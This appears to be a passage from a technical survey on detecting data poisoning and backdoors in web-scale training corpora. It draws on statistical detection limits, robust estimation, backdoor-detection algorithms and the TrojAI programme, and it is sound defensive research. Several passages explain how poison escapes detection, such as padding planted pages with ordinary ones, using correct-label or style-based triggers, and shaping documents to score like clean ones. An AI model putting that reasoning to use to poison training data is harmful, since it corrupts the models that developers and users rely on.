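Even the total can't be measured if the poison doesn't look bad. An attacker who wants a model to favour one company over its rival could post only true, flattering statements about that company. A fact-checker would count all of those pages as accurate, so they would fall under P.

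Assumptions about B can help distinguish poisoning from accidental error. If the defender knew that accidental errors about the drug were independent, 400 pages with the same error would be very strong evidence of another cause. But a shared misconception would produce the same pattern. Treating benign error as random label noise excludes shared misconceptions, the case in which poison is hardest to recognise.

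### What a trusted sample adds

A defender who can't describe benign error might still have examples of it. Suppose they hold a trusted sample, a set of documents that contains the usual mistakes but no poison. Write P₀ for its distribution, which combines P and B in their normal proportions. The suspect corpus then has the distribution

(1 − π)P₀ + πQ,

and π is the poison rate, the same number as ε₁. The defender no longer has to decide which documents are wrong, only how the suspect corpus differs from the trusted sample. Statisticians call the task of finding π mixture proportion estimation.

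*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) showed that comparing the distribution of ordinary pages, P₀, with that of the contaminated data is not enough to determine π, the share of pages the attacker planted. That share could be larger than it seems if the attacker also planted ordinary pages. The paper therefore requires that Q, the distribution of planted pages, cannot be written as a mixture of P₀ and something else. This condition is now known as irreducibility. When it holds, π is the smallest share of new material that can explain the difference between the ordinary and contaminated distributions.

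The calculation relies on dilution. If poison makes up a share π of the corpus, the share of every kind of document that the attacker doesn't plant falls to 1 − π times its original value. The defender therefore looks for the kind of document whose share has fallen by the largest proportion, and that proportion is π.

The table uses made-up figures and a poison rate of 1%, far above the rate for the 250 documents, so that the changes are visible. In one case, the attacker plants only pages that repeat a myth. In the other, half of the planted pages are randomly selected ordinary text.

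| Kind of page | Trusted sample | Only myths planted | Half myths, half ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Scattered errors | 39% | 38.61% | 38.805% |
| Repeats the myth | 1% | 1.99% | 1.495% |
| Largest relative fall | | 1% | 0.5% |

When the attacker plants only myths, the defender recovers the true rate of 1%, even though the myth was already in circulation. Padding the myths with ordinary pages breaks the irreducibility condition and halves the estimate. The missed half has the same distribution as the background, so training on it is like training on a few more ordinary pages. The estimate is still a valid lower bound on how much the attacker planted.

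An attacker who sticks to one subject will usually satisfy the condition, because the planted pages leave out most of what the web contains. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) states that the condition fails when every kind of item could come from either source. That is true when there are only a few kinds, as in the table, but not always when the data are continuous. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two bell curves with the same spread and different centres. Both cover every number, but far enough out in one direction the first becomes vanishingly rare compared with the second, which satisfies the condition. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general condition that also determines the proportion. Any such condition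 is an assumption about Q, which an adversary controls in this setting.

The trusted sample doesn't have to be clean. Blanchard and colleagues wanted to train software to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays, but physicists can't obtain a pure sample of either. They proved that two mixed samples are enough under two conditions. For poisoning, the first condition is that the trusted sample has a lower poison rate than the suspect corpus. The second is that irreducibility holds in both directions, meaning there are ordinary pages that the attacker would practically never plant and planted pages that would practically never arise by accident. Poison that only copies a popular myth fails the second condition. With a completely clean trusted sample, the same poison would show up as a rise in the myth's share.

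Blanchard, Lee and Scott show how to compute a lower bound on π from finite samples, whatever the distributions are, so a defender can sometimes be confident that new material is present. They also prove that finite samples give no useful upper bound in general, because the new material could be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from the old. Their proof does not apply when the number of possible items is finite, as it is for documents of limited length, but there are so many possible documents that this exception is little help in practice.

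For web text, the hardest requirement is that the trusted sample match today's background. A defender could use a crawl from before the attack, but the web changes for innocent reasons too. If a defender compared a 2021 crawl with the 2023 crawl that the Slovak content farm flooded, they would correctly find that more than a third of the 2023 documents were of a new kind. But all of that would presumably be benign error, and a few hundred planted documents would be a tiny part of the difference.

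## Detecting extra bad documents against an uncertain background

In the two-layer model, no test can distinguish poison from accidents unless the defender assumes something about the accidents. The simplest assumption is that the defender knows how many to expect. A surplus of bad documents then needs another explanation, but the less precisely the defender knows the expected number, the larger the surplus must be to be detectable.

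### Counting bad documents

In the running example, each of a billion documents has a 1% chance of containing an accidental error. If the errors are independent, the number of bad documents varies around ten million with a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3,150.

The attacker's 250 documents add less than a tenth of a standard deviation to the total number of bad documents. Even a defender who checked every document perfectly and knew the 1% background rate exactly would learn almost nothing from that total about whether an attack had occurred. Particle physicists usually want five standard deviations before they announce a discovery, a convention that Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells (2020), in *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments*, call somewhat arbitrary. By that standard, an attacker would have to plant nearly 16,000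 documents before the defender could detect the attack from the total.

The same 250 documents are easy to detect in a small slice. Suppose that 10,000 documents share a subject and all 250 are among them. The defender expects about 100 bad documents, with a standard deviation of about 10, and finds about 350, a surplus of 25 standard deviations.

Astronomers have the same problem when they count photons to look for a faint source. *Significance of an excess in a counting experiment* (Vianello, 2017) gives a formula for the ideal case, in which the observer knows the background rate exactly. With 100 background counts expected, a source must add about 54 to have an even chance of passing the five-standard-deviation test, and about 85 to have a 99% chance. An attacker who planted a few dozen documents in the slice would therefore often escape notice even if the background rate were known exactly.

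### Searching a million slices

The defender usually doesn't know which slice to check, and if they check a million, some will have large surpluses by chance. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, they can allow each slice only a 5-in-100-million chance of raising one. This sets the threshold at about 5.3 standard deviations. By an exact calculation, the threshold for a slice of 10,000 is 58 extra bad documents, well below the 250.

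Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, because an experiment that searches many places is more likely to find a chance excess in one of them. The threshold that corrects for it rises very slowly, from about 6.5 standard deviations for a search of a billion slices to about 7.4 for a trillion. But *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) warns that the definition of "elsewhere" is ambiguous, so the size of the correction depends partly on judgment. A defender could slice a corpus by topic, website, phrase or date, and could repeat the search for every new crawl.

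The choice of slices matters more than their number. With a million slices of 10,000 documents, the average document would belong to ten slices, but the search works only if one slice contains most of the poison. If the planted documents share a phrase but the defender slices by topic, the 250 might be spread across 25 slices, with ten in each. Each slice would then have a surplus of about one standard deviation, far below the detection threshold.

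### When the background rate varies

So far, every slice has had the same background rate of 1%. On the real web, measured rates differ between sites, languages and years, often by many percentage points. Suppose that the true rate varies from slice to slice with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the defender can't predict which slices are worse. In a slice of 10,000 documents, one percentage point is 100 documents. Independent sources of variation combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard deviation becomes

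√(10² + 100²) ≈ 100.5.

The surplus of about 250 documents is now only 2.5 standard deviations. If the rates followed a bell curve, a search of a million slices would find more than 6,000 clean ones with a surplus at least this large by chance. But rates can't fall below zero, so they can't follow a bell curve exactly, and a distribution with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of one percentage point must have a long tail of slices with high rates of bad documents. If the rates followed an exponential distribution, a common one with such a tail, about 30,000 clean slices would have a surplus as large as the poisoned slice's.

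The table compares this with slices whose rate the defender knows exactly.

| Background rate in a slice of 10,000 | Standard deviation of the bad-document count | Surplus when 250 are planted |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 10 | 25 standard deviations |
| Exactly 10% | 30 | 7.5 |
| Exactly 50% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 1%, give or take 0.2 points | 22 | 11 |
| 1%, give or take 0.5 points | 51 | 4.9 |
| 1%, give or take 1 point | 100 | 2.5 |

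A 1% background that is uncertain by one percentage point hides the poison as well as a 50% background that the defender knows exactly. Uncertainty about the background gives an attacker more cover than the size of the background does. To find the 250 poisoned documents in a search of a million slices, the defender would have to predict each slice's background rate to within about 0.45 percentage points.

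Larger slices don't solve the problem. Random variation in the count grows with the square root of the slice's size, but the error from a wrong rate grows in proportion to the size. With one percentage point of uncertainty in the rate, this error exceeds the random variation in any slice of more than about 100 documents. This also explains why Bhattiprolu and colleagues found that uncertainty about the background reduces a result's expected significance much more when the signal is small relative to the background. The 250 planted documents are two and a half times the background in the slice, but only 0.0025% of the background in the whole corpus.

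Vianello notes that many practitioners divide the surplus by the square root of the expected background, which treats the background estimate as exact and can greatly overstate the significance of the result. In the slice, that calculation gives 25 standard deviations whether or not the 1% is reliable. A simple check is to repeat the test with the highest plausible background. If comparable slices suggest that the rate could be a fifth higher, the defender should expect 120 bad documents instead of 100, and the 350 still stand out, but they wouldn't if the rate could be four times higher.

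### Higher criticism

A defender may do better by using software to score how suspicious each document is than by counting bad documents, because a few planted documents can stand out among the highest scores even when they barely change the total count. Statisticians call this problem sparse mixture detection. In the standard version, the scores of ordinary documents follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of planted documents follow the same curve shifted up by μ. The defender has to decide whether any of the scores come from the shifted curve.

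Higher criticism is a test for this purpose. Its name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who introduced the idea with a story that Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, retell. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole set of tests with the statistic

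√n × (share significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)),

where n is the number of tests and α is 5%. The psychologist's result is −0.43, and Tukey suggested that 2 or more would show that something was really there.

Donoho and Jin extended the idea by computing the statistic at many levels of α and taking the largest value. To apply it to documents, the defender converts each score into a p-value, the chance that an ordinary document would score at least as high. The defender doesn't need to know how many documents are planted or how far their scores have shifted.

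Whether the test succeeds depends on both of those numbers. If ε is the poison rate, write ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n), so that β measures how rare the planted documents are and r measures how strongly they stand out. When n is very large, detection is possible if r is above the boundary

ρ(β) = β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4,

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1.

No test does better than guessing below the boundary. Donoho and Jin proved that, above it, higher criticism works whenever a test designed for the exact values of ε and μ would.

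For 250 planted documents in a billion, β is about 0.734 and the boundary is 0.234, which corresponds to a shift of about 3.1 standard deviations. A shift of that size is only enough to tell that the corpus contains some poison. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) shows that a defender can pick out most of the poisoned documents only if r is greater than β, which here requires a shift of about 5.5 standard deviations. Finding all 250 with no false alarms would take a shift of about 9.8.

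These thresholds are limits that apply as n grows, and 3.1 is optimistic for a corpus of a billion documents. A shift of 4 is more realistic. About 125 of the planted documents would then score above 4, but so would about 31,700 ordinary ones, and that number varies by about 180 by chance, which is more than the planted documents would add. Above 6, however, the defender should expect about six planted documents and only one ordinary one. The most informative scores are therefore higher than the typical planted score, sometimes twice as high. With a shift of 3.1, twice the typical planted score is 6.2, and the defender should expect less than one document of either kind above that, which is too few to reveal the planting.

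A shift of 4 still isn't enough to identify the planted documents. If the defender flagged every document scoring above 5, they would catch about 40 of the 250, along with about 290 ordinary documents. With a shift of 5.5 and a cutoff of 5.5, they would catch about 125 and flag about 19 ordinary ones.

For an attack this small, higher criticism has almost no advantage over looking at the single highest score, since both need nearly the same shift. It helps more when the poison is more common. With 25,000 planted documents, higher criticism would in theory need a shift of only 0.7, compared with 1.9 for the highest score.

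Planted scores can differ from ordinary ones by more than a shift. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) derives a detection boundary for many other distributions of planted scores and proves that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. The paper also restates a formula for planted scores with a different variance. If their variance is half that of ordinary scores, the shift needed in the example rises from 3.1 to 3.8, and if it is one and a half times as large, the shift falls to 2.4. Planted documents that all look about equally suspicious are therefore harder to detect than ones that vary, because fewer of them have extreme scores.

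### When the clean scores are uncertain

Higher criticism needs an accurate distribution of ordinary scores, especially at the extremes. Suppose the standard deviation of ordinary scores is 1.06 but the defender believes it is 1. An unpoisoned corpus would then contain between seven and eight documents with scores above 6, when the defender expects one. Planting 250 documents with a shift of 4 would produce slightly fewer, so the defender could mistake the 6% error in the standard deviation for an attack.

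Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, met this problem when they compared the activity of thousands of genes in two types of leukaemia. The textbook distribution did not match the observed scores, so they rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then calculated how often chance would produce a result as strong as theirs. Simulations that assumed a bell curve gave a probability of about 0.00005, but randomly shuffling the real data gave about 0.01. The result was significant either way, but the probability differed by a factor of about 200 depending on how they modelled the background.

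A defender can avoid modeling the background mathematically by comparing two sets of documents. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) adapts the higher criticism test to two tables that count the same categories, such as how often each phrase occurs in an old crawl and a new one. The method tests each category separately and combines the p-values, so it can detect small changes in a few categories without knowing in advance which ones changed. But its null hypothesis is that both tables have the same underlying frequencies, so it would also detect innocent changes between the two crawls.

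### Tolerant testing

It is more useful to test whether a corpus has changed by more than innocent causes can explain, which is called tolerant testing. The defender sorts documents into *k* kinds and has a reference distribution that gives the normal share of each. They choose a total variation distance *a* that innocent change could produce and a larger distance *b* that would be alarming. They then test whether the corpus is within *a* of the reference or at least *b* away.

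Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out how many documents this takes. Apart from constant factors and at most one factor of log k, the number is

√k / b² + (k / log k) × max(a/b², (a/b²)²).

Without any tolerance, a is zero and only the first term remains. For a million kinds of document and an alarming distance of 1%, the test then needs about 10 million documents. If the defender allows for an innocent change of half a percentage point, the second term adds about 180 million. In this case, the defender can allow for a change of only about 0.03 percentage points without needing many more documents.

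The amount of data needed depends on a/b², not on the ratio a/b. If the change to be detected and the limit on innocent change both shrink to a tenth of their size, the defender therefore needs about a hundred times as much data. At the example's poison rate of 0.000025%, the first term alone is 16 quadrillion documents, or 16 million times the size of the corpus. These figures are for the worst case, in which the difference is spread thinly over many kinds of document. Poison concentrated in one kind is much easier to find, but only if the defender can predict the normal share of that kind.

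More data can't help detect an attack when innocent changes could shift the distribution as much as the attack does. In a corpus of a billion documents, 250 poisoned documents make up 0.000025%. If innocent changes could shift the distribution by that much, a test that allows for all such changes must also miss some 250-document attacks. One modest website going offline could cause a shift of that size.

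The choice of test also affects how much error in the reference a defender can tolerate. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) studies tolerant testing partly for particle physics, where the predictions to be tested come from imperfect simulations. In its basic model, the data are d noisy measurements, and the distance from the reference is the sum of the absolute deviations. The popular chi-squared test adds up the squared deviations instead. Both tests are equally good, up to constant factors, when the reference is exact. When it isn't, a test that adds up absolute deviations can tolerate a larger error in the reference before it loses power, about 32 times as large for a million measurements. The paper also points out that a failed test shows only that the data and the model disagree, which doesn't necessarily amount to a discovery. Similarly, a defender can't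 conclude from a failed test alone that someone has planted documents.

### Testing for a shift in the average

Another approach is to describe each document by a long list of numbers and test whether the average has moved. But bad documents also affect the average. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, study this problem for data drawn from a bell curve in d dimensions, when a share ε of the data may be arbitrary. The test must distinguish clean data with the usual mean from clean data with a mean at least α standard deviations away.

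If α is smaller than ε, no test can detect the shift, however much data it has, because the contaminated documents alone could create or hide a shift of that size. This applies roughly to poisoning if the 1% of benign errors are treated as the contamination and the poison as the cause of the shift. To move the average by 0.01 standard deviations, each of the 250 planted documents would have to lie 40,000 standard deviations from the centre, where a defender could spot it individually. The comparison is only rough because the theory lets the benign errors take the worst possible form, while real errors might partly cancel out, but a defender who relies on that is again making an assumption about benign error.

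Above this limit, detection is possible but takes more data. With a million dimensions, a shift of 0.1 and no contamination, a test needs about 100,000 documents, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With 1% contamination, it needs about 215,000 if the adversary is oblivious and a million if the adversary is adaptive. Benign error is closer to the oblivious case, because people don't choose their mistakes to suit a particular sample. But the test that needs only 215,000 documents is too slow to run in practice, and the paper gives strong evidence that every fast test needs a million against either adversary.

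### Confidence intervals with an unknown share of contamination

The defender may want to estimate a property of the clean documents, such as their average quality score, and to know how accurate the estimate is. A confidence interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, usually 95%. Statisticians have long known how to build one when they know the share of contaminated data. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) solved the case where they know only that the share is at most 5%.

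Their result concerns the mean of a bell curve under Huber contamination. If the statistician knows ε, the shortest reliable interval has a width of about

1/√n + ε.

If they don't, it has a width of about

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

For a billion clean documents, the first formula gives about 0.00003 standard deviations and the second about 0.22, again ignoring constant factors. The interval is about 7,000 times wider even though the data contain no contamination, because the statistician can't rule it out. A statistician with that doubt would need about e^1000 documents to match the precision of 1,000 documents known to be clean.

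The median is an equally accurate estimate whether or not anyone knows ε, but a statistician who doesn't know ε can't say how accurate it is. Since contamination can make bell curves with different centres look identical, an interval built without assuming a value of ε has to include every centre that could have produced the data.

Luo and Gao's interval relies on the very thin tails of a bell curve. If the true mean were much higher than it appears from the data, honest documents should produce more high scores than the defender sees, and an adversary who can only add data can't remove them. Each extreme quantile therefore limits how far the mean can lie in one direction. The method calculates these limits at many quantiles and keeps only the values of the mean that satisfy all of them. Distributions with heavier tails give weaker limits and wider intervals.

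### Yes-or-no data

The case closest to counting bad documents is even worse. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) considers data in which each item is a one or a zero, such as "bad" or "not bad". Suppose that 10% of the items are ones. The source might produce ones 10% of the time without any contamination, or it might produce only zeros and an adversary might have added all the ones. Both explanations predict the same data, so a valid confidence interval for the source's own rate must run from 0 to at least 10%, however large the sample is.

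In the running example, about 1% of documents are bad. If the defender knows only that contamination is at most 5%, the background rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1%, and the number of planted documents could be anywhere from zero to ten million.

Rates close to 0 or 1 are an exception. If a sample contains only 0s, the source's rate must be very low, because an adversary who only adds data can't hide the 1s that honest documents would have produced. Cho and colleagues show that this inference works as long as less than half of the data are contaminated. A defender who reads 10,000 documents and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the background rate is below about 0.15%.

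Grouping pages by website can also help. Suppose the corpus consists of 100,000 websites with 10,000 pages each, and an attacker fully controls 0.1% of the sites. If honest sites all have a 1% error rate, their counts cluster tightly around 100 bad pages, and sites with very different counts stand out. The interval for the background rate then shrinks to about 0.08 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. But this works only because all the honest sites share one rate.

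### Extensions of the result

Later work has found a similar penalty in other settings. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) extends the method to linear regression, which estimates how strongly one quantity depends on another. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend it to data with many dimensions. The best possible region is about as wide as it would be in one dimension with the amount of data divided by the number of dimensions, but no fast way to compute it is known. They prove that, for a broad class of algorithms, the work needed to reach a width of 1/√m grows like the number of dimensions raised to a power proportional to m. Estimating the mean has no such barrier, so the computational difficulty comes from not knowing ε.

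Confidence intervals can be narrower if the adversary has less freedom. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) assumes that contamination happens before measurement, so every item, good or bad, receives the same kind of random measurement error. This suits a laboratory that may receive some wrong samples but measures all of them properly. For a billion clean items, the interval is about 0.006 standard deviations wide if the size of the measurement error is known, and at least about 0.075 if it isn't. A developer who downloads a crawl sees only the final data and can't say how they were corrupted, and so has to use Huber's model, which gives much wider intervals.

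In some cases, uncertainty about ε also makes a short interval impossible. Cho and colleagues prove this for a random network in which some nodes are corrupt and can link to others however they like. The shortest valid interval for the rate at which honest nodes link to each other does not shrink even as the share of corrupt nodes falls to zero. An attacker who controls websites also controls their links, so a defender who uses link patterns might face a similar problem.

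### Assumptions that fail for web text

Most of these calculations treat documents as independent, but people copy text from one web page to another. If the 100 bad documents expected in a slice come as five errors with 20 copies each, their number has a standard deviation of about 45 instead of 10. Among a million clean slices, about five would then have a surplus as large as the one from 250 planted documents. Removing exact duplicates would help, but it would miss reworded copies.

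Words also cluster within documents. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) describes a finding that if a topical word has probability p of appearing in a text, it has a probability of about p/2 of appearing twice, when independence would predict p². *Deviance-style normalization for jointly overdispersed counts* (2026) found that a model that allows for this clustering described two sets of newsgroup posts and a set of Reuters articles better than a model that doesn't. For the larger newsgroup set, the fitted model implies that a word's count in a 300-word document has slightly more than twice the variance that independence would predict. A defender who looks for unusually frequent phrases without allowing for clustering will raise too many alarms.

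The counting examples also assume that someone can recognise every bad document. Suppose instead that software catches half of the bad documents and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The poisoned slice of 10,000 would still stand out by about 10 standard deviations if the defender knew both rates exactly. If the false-alarm rate varied between slices by half a percentage point, the surplus would fall to about 2.4 standard deviations. A mediocre detector with stable errors can therefore be more useful than a better one whose errors depend on the subject.

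Sparse mixture detection treats the shift in the planted documents' scores as fixed, but an attacker who knows roughly what a filter looks for can reduce it by writing documents that score like ordinary ones. If the shift falls below the detection boundary, no analysis of those scores will reveal the planted documents.

Poisoning is easiest to detect in slices of the data that should contain almost no documents. If a phrase never appears in unpoisoned text, 250 documents that contain it are conspicuous, whatever the error rate in the rest of the corpus. But the defender has to think of looking for that phrase and be confident that its normal frequency is close to zero. New product names, jokes and software errors also go from no documents to hundreds between one crawl and the next.

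## Telling planted patterns from natural ones

Counting how often a phrase appears can't show whether a phrase that has suddenly become common is a planted trigger or a new product name. Reading the documents or measuring their effect on a model may help. But ordinary data also contain rare patterns that sharply change a model's output, and some of them look just like backdoors.

### Triggers as features

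Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can detect backdoors in general without some assumption about the data or the attack. Their examples come from image classifiers, but the argument isn't specific to images.

One definition of a feature is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears in a photo. A trigger fits this definition, so every backdoor corresponds to a feature. Any difference between planted and natural features must then lie in what they do or where they came from.

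A pattern's effect on a model is little help in telling whether someone planted it, because natural data contain rare features with the same effect. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, has a class called "tennis ball". Adding a small tennis ball to a photo of something else can make a classifier label the photo "tennis ball", even though nobody has tampered with the training data. Earlier researchers found that deer antlers work the same way in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

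It isn't always possible to tell from the data whether a feature was planted. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto photos of cats and left the label "cat" unchanged. A classifier trained on these photos was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Every label was still correct, and a cat in a hat is a plausible photo. A detector that caught the hats by their effect on the classifier would also catch natural features with a similar effect, such as tennis balls.

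These examples illustrate the claim but don't prove it. The tennis ball example is the weaker one because the picture does contain a tennis ball, so the classifier's answer isn't simply wrong. The two-layer model of contamination does give a proof, but only for a more abstract setting in which benign error can take any form. Both arguments rule out a detector that works against every attack on every kind of data, but they don't rule out detecting a particular attack when the defender's assumptions are right.

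Some rare phrases that occur naturally in text set off a fixed output, much as a planted trigger would. For example, a model given the opening words of a common software licence will often reproduce the rest word for word. The output is harmless, and nobody planted the phrase to affect a model.

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) study attacks that shift every poisoned input by the same amount. They prove that success depends on the poison rate, the size and direction of the shift, and the distribution of the clean data. For a shift of a given size, the most effective direction is the one in which clean data thin out fastest. The best triggers are therefore unusual, which helps defenders, but only if they know what clean data look like.

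### What detectors assume

Many detectors assume that a model represents planted and clean examples differently. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and these detectors search the lists for outliers or a suspicious cluster. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the defence can design poison whose representations don't separate from those of clean examples.

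Separation can also fail without any such effort. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied an attack that changes 3% of CIFAR-10's labels and none of its pictures. They checked whether each picture's label matched those of the most similar pictures. They scored this test by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random planted example as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

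The test scored 0.546 on an attack that labelled dogs as cats when it used a network trained on the poisoned labels to measure how similar pictures were. It scored 0.967 with a public model that had never seen those labels, and 0.995 with a network trained on the correct labels, which a real defender wouldn't have. Training on the wrong labels had evidently made the mislabelled dogs look similar to real cats. A developer could apply the same idea to text by scoring documents with a model that has never trained on the suspect crawl, although that model will have learned from other web text.

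Other detectors rely on the trigger having a certain size or shape. A detector designed to find small or faint marks misses the hat. In text, a detector may look for odd words, but a trigger can also be a style of writing. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that deletes out-of-place words from a model's input. On WebQA, a question-answering dataset, it cut the attack success rate from 85% to 6% for a backdoor triggered by inserted words, but only from 99% to 93% for one triggered by style. On three other datasets, it often did little even against inserted words.

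A defender can instead assume that planted examples don't help the model with clean inputs. Poison with correct labels can break this assumption, because it also teaches the model something true. Khaddaj and colleagues tested a detector based on this assumption against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. In seven of them, a model trained on the filtered data correctly labelled at least 82% of pictures containing the trigger, close to its accuracy on clean ones. In the eighth, where correctly labelled poison made up 10% of the data, the figure was only 71%. Someone who promotes a company by posting true, flattering statements would pose a similar problem for a detector that looks for documents whose removal would improve the model.

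The remaining assumption is that every natural feature that matters occurs in more examples than an attacker can plant. If so, a learner can safely ignore anything rarer. Methods that divide the data and let several models vote rely on this assumption for their guarantees. But some features that matter are rare. The obscure drug in the running example has 400 documents and the attacker plants 250, so a rule that ignored patterns with up to 250 documents would barely keep the drug and would discard many subjects with fewer documents.

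These assumptions explain why the same detector can succeed in one study and fail in another. SPECTRE flags outliers in a model's internal representation. In Dey and Islam's tests, it cut the success rate of one label-changing attack from nearly 100% to about 1%, but only by deleting a fifth of every class. Against one attack in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, accuracy on triggered pictures was about 20% with or without SPECTRE.

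### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they consider models trained on random parts of the data. Let g(k) be the average output of these models on examples that have a certain feature, when exactly k other examples with that feature were in the training data. "Output" here means how strongly the model favours the example's label over the alternatives. The feature's strength is

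s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the effect of one more example. One more photo with some sky in it changes almost nothing, so sky is a weak feature. One more photo of a rare dog breed can noticeably improve accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong one.

The assumption is that, at a particular k, the trigger is stronger by some margin than any other feature with the same number of examples. The argument for this is that a successful backdoor has little effect on a model trained without the poison and a large effect on one trained with it, so the effect must rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added.

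The detection algorithm has five steps:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the data. The experiments used 100,000.
2. For each training example, fit a linear formula that predicts a model's output on it from which other examples were in the model's half. The formula gives each of those examples a weight.
3. Search for a group of examples that raise the outputs on one another much more than outside examples do. An exact search is too slow, and the defender doesn't know the group's size. The algorithm therefore tries several sizes, starts from 1,000 random groups of each, and swaps members for as long as that helps.
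4. Score each example by how often it ends up in these groups, with less weight for larger groups.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, usually 10% of the data, and train a new model.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the linear formulas are accurate, their weights give a good estimate of any feature's strength. They also prove that the best possible group in step 3 contains exactly the examples with the trigger, as long as the defender knows the group's size and the trigger is stronger than competing features by a wide enough margin. The required margin grows with the number of poisoned examples and with the fourth root of the dataset's size. The proofs don't cover the approximate search, and they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature.

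In the eight experiments, attackers poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. Without a defence, the models labelled between 11% and 76% of triggered pictures correctly. After the algorithm removed the examples it flagged, they labelled 83–85% correctly, but their accuracy on clean pictures fell by about two or three percentage points. The detector that looks for examples that don't help with clean inputs did slightly better in six of the eight experiments, but much worse in one, where it reached only 71%.

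One experiment also showed a gap in the argument for the assumption. A successful backdoor must be strong at some k, but that may not be the k where the defender measures it. In the experiment, 5% of the data was poisoned and the researchers trained on half of the data at a time. Half of the poison was already enough for the full effect, so one more poisoned example added nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The AUROC of the strength estimates was only 0.61, but it rose to 0.99 when the researchers trained on 30% of the data at a time. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know.

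Web text would be much harder to screen this way. No developer could train a large language model 100,000 times, and removing 10% of a billion documents would discard 100 million. Rare subjects, like the dog breed, also count as strong features by this definition. In a web corpus, 250 pages about a small village or 250 copies of a licence might strengthen one another as much as 250 planted documents would. CIFAR-10 has only ten broad classes, so the experiments provide little evidence about this.

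Khaddaj and colleagues answer part of this objection. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, so a detector that flags it has found a real weakness. This argument supports flagging the tennis ball but gives little reason to delete the pages about the village.

### Natural backdoors

A natural backdoor is trigger-like behaviour that a model learns from data nobody poisoned. It usually comes from an accidental correlation, one of the four kinds of benign error in web text. For example, if a variable name happens to be common in faulty programs, a model could learn to label any program containing it as faulty.

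Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for natural backdoors in language models for code. They used trigger inversion, which searches a finished model for an input pattern that flips its answers. They found that natural backdoors were common across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. These backdoors were less effective than planted ones, but the inputs that triggered them were harder to distinguish from clean inputs in the model's internal representation. Bias in the training data was one cause, while the details of the training procedure made little difference. Models trained on the same dataset also tended to share natural backdoors, which is consistent with the data being a cause.

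The largest body of evidence on false alarms comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran from 2020. Teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on hundreds of models, some with planted backdoors and some without. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. Across the 12 rounds it examines, there were 126 such models out of 1,730 clean ones, or about 7%. In nine of those rounds, the share was 4–14%.

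Different teams often raised false alarms about the same models, which suggests that something about those models resembled a backdoor. In one round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Reese and colleagues caution that the reviews may have produced natural backdoors, or the detectors may simply have performed poorly on models trained on an unfamiliar dataset.

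The testers also searched for natural triggers by optimising small patches to make traffic-sign recognition models misread a sign. None of the patches comparable to a planted trigger worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. The testers concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to be distorting the programme's scores. Yet the report's closing chapter describes false positives as a persistent challenge and says natural weaknesses often caused them. The patch experiment can't resolve this disagreement, because it used a round in which only one of 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by half of the teams. Rounds with many false alarms would have provided a better test.

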